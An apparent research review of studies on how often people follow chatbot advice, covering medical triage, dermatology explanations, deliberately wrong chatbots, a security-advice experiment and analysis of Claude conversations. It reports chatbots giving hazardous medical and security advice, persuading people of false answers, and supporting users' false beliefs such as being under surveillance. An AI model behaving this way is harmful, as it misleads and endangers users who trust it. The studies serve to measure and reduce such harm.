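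Part of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message lacked information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the person gave more information later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

At least 47% of the people to whom GPT-4o named a relevant condition did not list it in their final answer. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but no more than 34.5% of its users' final answers contained one. The 47% minimum assumes that all the users who listed one had learned of it from GPT-4o. The same calculation gives at least 53% for Command R+.

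The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants had to choose among them. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Participants therefore did not necessarily reject good advice out of stubbornness. Two participants explained their choices partly by treating the model like a person; one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some symptoms and used them to test the model's suggestions, and some participants steered a conversation away from a mistake.

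The models also gave some hazardous advice. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o told that participant to go to an emergency room. It told the other that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache, and to rest in a dark room, drink water and consider a painkiller. Someone with a real bleed who followed this advice could die at home, and would have had no reason to think that leaving out "suddenly" had changed the answer.

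A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors ask questions because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and that a chatbot for the public would need the same skill. This kind of error is hard to find by testing the model alone, because the tester normally supplies the whole scenario.

The team also replaced the participants with a second AI that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human participants. Their scores barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A developer who used simulated patients to estimate how often people follow advice would be measuring how one model responds to another.

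The study has a cleaner denominator than most because the 101 people who dropped out after seeing a scenario were spread fairly evenly over the four groups (between 20 and 30 in each). Its main results still do not give the rate at which users followed advice, because they do not compare what each model recommended with what its user chose. A user who wrongly stayed at home may have followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

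Following hazardous advice and failing to follow correct advice have different consequences for safety, and the second could easily be more common. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers are hazardous and everyone follows them. In every 100 conversations, those answers put two people at risk. Suppose also that 40% of people don't follow correct answers, and that a quarter of them do something dangerous instead. That puts about ten more people at risk (98 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 9.8). Most of those ten might have made the same choice without a chatbot, so it would be unfair to blame the system for harming them. But a warning that made people more suspicious of every answer could protect some people from hazardous advice while leading more people to reject correct advice and do something dangerous.

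### Explanations that sound right

The Columbia experiment in which physicians resisted wrong advice also tested members of the public, who did not resist it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 people without medical training photographs of moles and asked whether each was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Nature Medicine published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI.

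Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Some saw only its verdict and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, a set of similar pictures, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

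| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The AI's verdict alone accounts for about two-thirds of the 21-point fall, so most of the fall came from people deferring to the AI rather than from its written explanation. In the researchers' statistical model, the explanation added 4.8 points to the loss caused by a wrong verdict (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so the extra effect is real but its size is quite uncertain.

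The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% because it was usually right. With written explanations, this gain would disappear if the AI were right in less than about 61% of cases (0.61 × 13.4 ≈ 0.39 × 21.1). The break-even point for the other three displays is between 61% and 63%, so the explanations seem to have moved people further towards the AI's answer without making them better at telling when it was wrong. The calculation assumes that people would defer as much to a less accurate AI, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

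There were only two possible answers, so anyone who gave up a correct answer on a photograph the AI misjudged adopted the AI's answer. Participants working alone got 69.7% of all the photographs right. If they would have done equally well on the ones the AI misjudged, a fall of 21.1 points means that, on balance, about 30% of the people who would have been right switched. The same calculation for the bare verdict gives about 21%. The true figures would be higher if people found those photographs unusually hard, and lower if they found them easy.

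Someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may dangerously delay treatment, while someone who makes the opposite mistake probably books an unnecessary appointment. The 21-point figure includes both kinds of mistake. In one example from the paper, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and its explanation described features, such as asymmetry, that a reader could persuade herself she saw. The written explanations seldom described signs that were absent. More often they cited vague criteria that the mole only partly met, which are harder for a layperson to dispute.

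Laypeople also relied on written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that they were more confident in their wrong answers after reading one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A more hesitant model might do less harm, but it might also help people less when it is right.

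The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. Unaided, they got only 11.5% of first diagnoses right, so they had little accuracy to lose when the AI was wrong. If a quarter of the doctors who were right had given up their answer, the score would have dropped by only about three percentage points. The physicians usually didn't know the answer, so knowing it can't be the main reason they resisted the AI. The medical students, 320 of whom did the same task, deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people.

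Xu and colleagues also report that the laypeople who deferred to the AI scored lower before they had any help, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest. If this is right, the people with most to gain from advice are the easiest to mislead. However, the researchers counted people as deferential if they got wrong every photograph that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI but was bad at recognising moles could also meet that definition, so part of the link comes from the definition itself.

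People may also defer more to an AI when they see its answer before forming their own opinion. The share of physicians who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's verdict and written explanation first than when they decided first. Among laypeople, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash have not written down a diagnosis beforehand, so seeing the AI's answer first is probably the usual order at home.

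### Newer systems

The models in these experiments are old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. Bean's team expects newer models to score higher on medical tests but is unsure whether people using them will do better. Better models should give fewer hazardous instructions and perhaps ask more of the questions a doctor would, but people may still leave out symptoms or pick the wrong suggestion from a list.

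Some recent studies test products without users. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians under 16 conditions, and it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the way researchers pose the questions causes some of such failures. The 52% figure measures how often the chatbot gave false reassurance. Multiplying it by the rate at which people followed advice in a different experiment would give a misleading estimate of how many people stay at home, because the errors may be more obvious in one set of cases than in the other.

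Researchers have begun to study whether people check what chatbots tell them. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes an experiment in which a chatbot called Aida made false health claims to 477 adults. People accepted the claims with more confidence when the chatbot used a chatty, humanlike style. Checking the facts protected people, but only about half did so. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which covers general questions as well as the effect of a warm style, found that people who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong, while people who found its answers difficult were more accurate. When the chatbot was right, people who trusted it more were more accurate.

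Researchers still avoid giving participants the most harmful advice directly. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India judged screenshots of medical conversations, some of which recommended more treatment than guidelines support. The researchers used screenshots instead of live conversations partly so that nobody facing a similar decision would receive such advice, and they told participants afterwards which treatments matched the guidelines. This design is responsible, but it can only show what people think of advice given to someone else.

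Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a much larger trial, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses and decide what care to seek. Veeva's description of the design, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, says that the researchers compare these decisions with each person's first guess and with the model's performance alone. If they also match each decision to the advice that person received, they could separately count the people who gave up a right answer because DeepSeek was wrong and those who kept a wrong answer after DeepSeek had corrected it.

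## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong advice

Most of the medical experiments compared people's final decisions with the correct ones, but didn't match each decision to the advice the person received. Researchers can make that match by deciding in advance what the chatbot will recommend. Jones and colleagues did this in more than 2,900 recorded conversations, in which some of the chatbots gave wrong advice every time.

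### A chatbot with a bad record

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

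The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after every round, and the 128 in the second did not. For the fifth round, both experiments used a question the student had been unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned people to learn the answers or not. Its fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The share who switched after a conversation was:

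| Experiment | Average confidence beforehand | Learned the right answers | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The high rates in the first two experiments may partly reflect uncertainty, since people who are unsure of an answer may change it without much persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of such a change as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At 21% confidence the chance is about 40%, so the 61% rate is only 21 points above what guessing would produce. The adviser's last answer was also correct for about half the participants in those two experiments.

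The third experiment is a better guide to how people respond to wrong advice, because fewer than 3% of people this confident would switch by guessing. Students who had learned that the adviser was wrong four times in a row followed it 21% of the time. Students who had the same adviser but never learned the answers followed it 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an adviser that had always been right. With about 50 people in each group, the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so the adviser's bad record had no detectable effect on students who never learned of it.

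The 67% may be the most relevant figure for a good product. It is the share of students who followed the chatbot's first mistake after seeing it proved right four times, even though the mistake contradicted a belief they had held with near certainty. The share was 38% among students who used an equally accurate chatbot but never saw it proved right. Learning the right answers protected people from a bad chatbot but seems to have made them more likely to follow a rare error by a good one.

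All these rates may slightly understate how often people switch in response to bad advice, because the chatbot did not always give it. In the third experiment, the chatbot abandoned its assigned answer in 8.1% of conversations, mostly in the last round. When researchers told it to defend day five in the sourdough question, it abandoned that answer 54% of the time. People rarely switched after the chatbot did this, but they were still counted in the total.

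Other features of the design probably push the rates up. The researchers chose questions that people find hard. In a pretest, the average participant got 47% right, about the same as tossing a coin. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, and the rules forbade looking anything up. Jones and colleagues accept that people might judge the advice better if more were at stake.

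### Does the truth have an advantage?

Jones and colleagues found that chatbots argued less successfully for false claims than for true ones, which might protect people from wrong advice, but only when participants were already confident in their answer. When participants were 50% sure, a chatbot arguing for the truth did about one percentage point better than one arguing for a falsehood. At 90% the gap was about 17 points. Nearly all of it arose because people who started with the correct answer were harder to persuade the more confident they were. Even so, the statistical model predicts that 60% of people who were 90% sure of a correct answer would give it up.

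Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. They gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. True and false claims influenced unsure participants about equally, and someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug is more like them.

Correct answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones when the chatbot stated them without discussion. This suggests that conversation favored correct answers by exposing weak arguments, as it must have done with the sourdough. But conversation also persuaded far more people than a bare statement did (42% compared with 17% in the last round of the third experiment), so discussing a wrong answer with a chatbot was riskier overall than just reading it.

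People who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the wrong advice, though only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". Those who scored higher on a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thought did slightly better. Flattery early in the conversation was associated with more switching, but the researchers did not vary it at random, so it may not have been the cause.

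The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Decision-makers learned the right answer after each round. Over all five rounds, their final answer matched the chatbot's 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer in the last round, 63% followed the chatbot and 33% followed the human.

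This does not mean that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor, because the human advisers knew no more than the people they advised and often had to argue for an answer they had rejected themselves. Their messages were also much shorter, typically 56 characters compared with 237 for the chatbot. Being human can't have hurt their persuasiveness much, since about half of the people they advised mistook them for an AI.

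Participants' opinions of the adviser matched their behavior poorly. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had been wrong four times rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it in the last round. They gave the rating after learning the result of that round, which may explain part of the difference.

### People who did not ask

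Using a chatbot at home is optional, and many people given access to one in an experiment will not use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let participants choose whether to consult a chatbot on seven puzzles of a kind that invites a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five.

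In their first study, 121 participants worked alone and 238 had a version of ChatGPT on the screen. For each puzzle, the chatbot randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. Participants followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8%.

Both figures are shares of the occasions on which participants consulted the chatbot, not of the 359 participants or the 238 who had access to it. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants with access consulted it on about 53 and adopted its answer on about 42. The 79.8% therefore estimates how often people follow bad advice once they have received it, while 42% is closer to the rate among everyone with access.

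Many of those 42 mistakes would have happened anyway, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to think of themselves. Participants working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with a chatbot set to give wrong answers solved 31.5%, making about 14 more mistakes per 100 puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference to people who ignored it, only about a third of the wrong answers that participants took from it were mistakes they would not have made alone.

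We can also estimate from these numbers how many people gave up a right answer. If those who consulted the chatbot were as good at the puzzles as everyone else, they would have solved 45.8% of the 53 alone, or about 24. They lost 14 of these, or 59%. The true share would be higher if weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help. The 59% estimate is well below 79.8% and comparable to the 67% who abandoned a right answer in Jones's third experiment after seeing the chatbot proved right.

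Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The results fit that description, but because they include only people's answers, a participant who worked through the explanation and found it convincing looks the same as one who copied the answer. People also rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% compared with 7.3%), so at least some of them were checking.

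Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, although half its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall noticeably when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

Two further studies changed the conditions. In one, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers after asking the chatbot (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit). In the other, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They still followed wrong answers 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the other participants. The study combined payment with feedback, so the effect of the money alone is unclear. The result suggests that experiments with nothing at stake overstate how often people follow bad advice.

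### Bad security advice on a working computer

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recorded what people did to a working copy of Windows, rather than how they answered a quiz. They told 15 participants, none of them security professionals, to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help set it up. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice.

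Of the 15 participants, eight carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it, so 12 (80%) did at least one harmful thing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%. Lit and colleagues report that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks in the harmful way, but eight people following both pieces of bad advice and four following one would make 20. The lower count may leave out tasks that participants did not think they had finished. The rate per task is 53% or 67%, depending on which count is right.

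The researchers also classified whether participants trusted the advice. Six people received each piece of bad advice, but two ratings are missing from the published totals.

| Bad advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Open two extra ports in the firewall | 3 | 3 |
| Choose a very short password or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Leave the work laptop's drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
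| Turn off the automatic screen lock | 1 | 5 |

Two pieces of the advice show, on a very small scale, the difference between visible and hidden errors. Leaving a screen unlocked is obviously risky, and most participants rejected that advice. Using two antivirus programs sounds safer than using one, so only someone who knew that such programs interfere with each other could see the problem.

Passwords do not fit the pattern. Nearly everyone has heard that short ones are unsafe, yet most participants who got the bad advice made a weak password. The chatbot had told some of them that long passwords were outdated. Lit and colleagues think participants may have taken this as another change in the rules, since requirements vary between websites. If so, a plausible reason can lead people to ignore something they already know.

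Some people followed advice they doubted. One participant with no experience of firewalls carried out the instructions while having "little confidence in their correctness". Another asked the chatbot several times to justify its password advice, got no good reason, and still combined a person's name with a pet's. Of the participants who gave the chatbot low trust ratings, five ignored its advice and four followed it anyway, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the risk to those four.

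Participants had few alternatives, however. The laptop had no internet access, and the written tasks told them to set things up "based on the advice of the security AI chatbot", so refusing could feel like failing the task. The laptop also did not belong to them, so a weak password put nothing of theirs at risk. Someone at home could search for a second opinion or leave the settings alone, which makes 80% a poor estimate for home users. It may be more realistic for new employees, who often have to use whatever system the company provides.

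People also judged the chatbot by the parts of its advice they could check. When it correctly described where to find a setting, their trust tended to rise, even if its advice about that setting was bad. One participant raised their rating after the chatbot gave accurate directions for turning off the screen lock, although they said they would not have turned it off. The accuracy of the directions was often the only evidence people had of the chatbot's judgment, and it was weak evidence.

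### When the chatbot belongs to an organisation

One of Lit's participants said, "I trust it because I was told to use it". An employer's or company's name on a chatbot could plausibly make people less careful, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of existing experiments, found little direct evidence either way. Most of those experiments used search tools, quizzes or simulated advice instead of a real organisation's chatbot.

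The review distinguishes three things that researchers often treat as one: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. All 18 studies it classifies examined the effect on decisions, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. The distinction helps explain Lit's results, in which several participants suspected the advice, could not check it, and acted on it. Making such people more suspicious would probably achieve little unless they also had a way to check the advice.

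Blanchard and colleagues report that people tend to rely less on wrong answers when the answers cite sources or contain noticeable inconsistencies, while explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Citing sources may not always help, though. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors often accepted a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it.

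The review also discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The correct policy was on another page of the same website, but he had no particular reason to look for it. He lost only money, but a patient could act on a hospital chatbot's mistake in the same way.

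### Advice that changed little

By contrast, a chatbot's advice made no detectable difference in a donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. Participants chose how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. Compared with no advice, the result for ChatGPT is compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

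This is only weak evidence that people would resist a dangerous instruction, because the chatbot put little pressure on participants to change their minds. Nobody had told it to push people in any direction. It endorsed the participant's own plan in 87% of conversations, never challenged a plan outright, and named an amount in only 64% of conversations. The amounts it named averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested.

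The same model allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 tests when researchers asked it directly. Its advice was far less demanding when it talked with someone who had their own preferences. A developer who tested the model without users would have wrongly predicted the advice people would receive.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people accept plainly absurd advice in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as promised or to a stranger for $300. In one study, they received an AI recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd reasons "may actively undermine" the advice. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, likewise found that participants accepted ChatGPT's moral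 advice as readily without reasons as with them.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, summarise the result of Landes and colleagues as low adoption of badly justified advice. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the study used a sliding scale to measure how far participants' opinions moved, not how many people adopted the advice, and nobody had to act on it. Still, like the screen-lock result and the robot pointing to a dark room, it fits a pattern in which people comply less when they can see that something is wrong.

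That wariness may not carry over to the chatbot's later advice. In another study by Landes and colleagues, 490 participants asked a chatbot about their own problems. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. These participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those who received sensible answers rated it at +38. All participants then read a well-written recommendation about a dilemma, which they believed came from the same chatbot. It shifted both groups' opinions by about the same amount.

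Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who never learned the right answers. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the early rounds of the third experiment, these students accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones, so they were noticing some of the errors. By the last round, the students whose chatbot had always been wrong followed it at least as often as those whose chatbot had always been right.

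## What people do after asking a chatbot: follow-up studies and surveys

In most of the experiments with wrong advice, participants only had to choose an answer on a screen. Acting on advice in everyday life takes more effort, because people may have to book an appointment, start a difficult conversation or give up coffee. To find out whether people act on advice, researchers have questioned participants again weeks later, searched records of real chatbot conversations and surveyed the public.

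### A second questionnaire after two to three weeks

The most useful study is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2025, the trial recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or felt insecure in their job. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

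The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight discussed a personal problem and the ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest. The eight advice groups differed in whether the chatbot had detailed safety instructions, whether it was told to suggest concrete steps, and whether it received the participant's personal details. The researchers told all participants that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution.

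About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those in the advice groups who returned, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Even if everyone who dropped out had ignored the advice, the rate would still be about 72%.

These figures are shares of people, not of suggestions. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who followed only one could reasonably answer yes. People were more likely to report following advice when more of the chatbot's messages contained it, as would be expected if following one suggestion is enough for a yes. However, the researchers did not randomize the amount of advice, so there may be other reasons.

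Luettgau and colleagues also give rates by topic: 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below 75.6%, which suggests that the two calculations used different denominators.

### What the hobby group does to the headline figure

In the control group, 59.5% of people also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Nobody had asked for help with a problem, but GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange.

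The gap between the groups is therefore 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22), much smaller than 75.6%. Because the control group also received advice, the gap measures how much more often people report following advice about a personal problem than advice about a hobby. It does not show that the chatbot changed the behaviour of only 16 people in every 100. Part of the gap may come from the larger number of suggestions in the advice groups.

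Every group in the trial received advice, so the trial can't show what participants would have done without it. A man who sleeps badly may already have been planning to drink less coffee when GPT-4o suggested it. He would truthfully report following the advice, even though the chatbot hadn't changed what he did. It would be better to compare participants with people who had the same problems, talked to nobody, and later reported whether they had taken the same steps.

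The high rate in the control group also suggests that some people tend to say yes. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People who said they had followed the advice also reported better well-being, but this was equally true in the group that had talked about hobbies. Overall, the advice groups were no better off than the control group at the follow-up.

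Participants' stated intentions right after the conversation predicted well whether they later reported following the advice. This gives some support to experiments that measure only stated intentions. But participants reported both their intentions and their later behavior in questionnaires, so someone who exaggerated the first may well have exaggerated the second.

### Serious problems and high stakes

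Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice on small matters but ignore it on serious ones. They measured how serious each problem was by combining the participant's own rating with a language model's. Participants with moderately serious problems were the most likely to say they had followed the advice. Those with the most severe problems were the least likely, though 62% of them said they had followed it.

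A language model also rated the stakes of the main advice in each conversation, based on how consequential the action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people reported following high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely on a chatbot less when the stakes are higher, and that developers should therefore build in safeguards instead of counting on users' discretion.

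The data support a weaker version of that claim. People followed advice somewhat less often for the most severe problems. The estimated effect of stakes was also slightly negative, and its interval only just included zero, so people may have been a little more careful with high-stakes advice. The highest category had very few people, and the researchers left seven people in it off their chart because the groups were too small.

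High-stakes advice is also not necessarily dangerous. Advice to leave a job would be rated high-stakes whether it was wise or foolish, and so would advice to have a necessary operation. A person who follows 60% of such advice may be good at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The trial could not test this because too few of the suggestions were bad.

Giving GPT-4o access to participants' demographic information and questionnaire answers slightly increased the share who said they had followed its advice, to 77.7% compared with 73.6% without access. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 8 points. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots, which can draw on months of conversations. Neither the safety instructions nor the instruction to suggest concrete steps had a detectable effect on whether participants said they had followed the advice.

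Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users and people who had found the advice surprising were more likely to report following it. Unexpected advice therefore does not necessarily put people off, although advice that a filter has passed as safe is very different from dangerous advice.

### The replies that nobody saw

A second AI model checked every reply for harm before a participant saw it, and the system replaced flagged replies with newly generated ones. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%, 95% confidence interval about 0.6% to 1.4%) would have received at least one such message. The detailed safety instructions did not measurably reduce the number of harmful replies, but there were so few that the study could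 have detected only a large effect.

The true rate could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the filter had flagged. They trained the filter on about 6,300 examples of advice graded by doctors, therapists, career coaches and other professionals. In tests, it distinguished safe from harmful examples with 96% accuracy. But the professionals often disagreed with one another, with kappa values between 0.11 and 0.35, and the researchers removed the examples with the most disagreement. The filter therefore probably does worse on borderline advice in real conversations.

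The filter was ethically right, but it meant the trial measured how readily people follow mostly sound advice. The result may extend to advice with hidden errors, but it is not evidence about suggestions that look dangerous. Participants also came from the general population and had only one conversation, whereas some people in the incident reports had consulted a chatbot for months.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

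Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial in which participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and 992 people completed it. For one group, the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and for a third, it started afresh each day.

The researchers' "advice uptake" measure records stated intentions. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would act on that day's advice, but nobody checked whether they did.

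Agreement rose a little each day in all three groups. On the first day it was 0.3 to 0.4 points lower in both personalised groups than in the group without personalisation, and the gap later narrowed. This seems to contradict Luettgau's result, but personalisation can't fully explain the gap, because on the first day the memory of the chatbot that had one was still empty. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that different instructions may have made this chatbot behave differently.

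At the end of the study, participants had to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip and could earn up to $4 for valid ones. An AI assistant suggested 20 uses, ten of which the researchers considered impossible. Personalisation did not affect how many of the impossible uses people accepted. The task measured behaviour with money at stake, but it was a weak test of whether people accept absurd advice, because the "impossible" uses included weighing down paper and picking a deadbolt lock, which a participant could reasonably think a paperclip might do.

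After five days, participants were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert such as a therapist. Their comfort with asking people had fallen since the start in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire-based profile. If the same happens outside the laboratory, regular users may become less likely to ask someone who could spot a chatbot's mistake.

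### Regret in the chat logs

Real conversations avoid many of the weaknesses of experiments, because people bring their own problems and nobody has told them to ask for advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

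To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. One model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model classified the rest. The researchers looked for cases in which an AI might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions, and for signs that this had actually happened.

In about 270 conversations (0.018%), a user appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's guidance, and typically expressed regret. Many had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Some said afterwards that the words had not felt like their own, and others described arguments, rejection or being blocked.

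In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief that Claude had supported, which they showed by, for example, acting on it. Some believed that the police or intelligence services were watching them. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most of them expressed no regret, because they still held the belief.

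These figures are thousands of times smaller than the 75.6% in Luettgau's trial, but they do not conflict with it. Luettgau measured the share of people who followed the advice they received. Sharma and colleagues measured the share of conversations with visible signs of harm among all conversations, about 40% of which concerned software development. A conversation counts toward their 0.018% only if the user asked for guidance, acted on it, came to see it as a mistake and returned to the same conversation to mention it.

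Sharma and colleagues describe their figures as likely lower bounds. People who regret sending a message may never tell the chatbot, nor would those who still believe in a conspiracy theory have reason to express regret. The screening model also missed about one in ten of the relevant conversations.

The classifier could also have overcounted. If it wrongly flagged just one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%. The researchers compared its severity ratings with human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level, but this is a loose measure of agreement on a scale with only four levels.

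User ratings may also be unreliable for detecting harmful advice. In a separate set of logged, user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A person may like a confident script for a difficult message and learn only later that sending it was a bad idea.

Potentially harmful patterns were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%), compared with about 5% in health and wellness and less than 1% in software development. But researchers can rarely tell from the logs whether a person with a symptom went to a doctor, so they have to ask.

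### People who did not see a doctor

Three surveys from late 2025 and early 2026 asked people what they did after consulting an AI about their health. Gallup polled 5,660 American adults for West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). King's Health Partners (2026) worked with King's College London and others to survey 2,093 adults in the UK. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults.

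| Survey | Who is in the denominator | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Americans who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | Did not see a provider they would otherwise have seen, because of what the AI told them | 14% |
| King's Health Partners | People in the UK who had asked AI for health advice | Decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said | 21% |
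| KFF | Americans who had used AI for physical health in the past year | Did not follow up with a doctor or other provider | about 42% |
| KFF | Americans who had used AI for mental health in the past year | Did not follow up with a mental health professional | about 58% |

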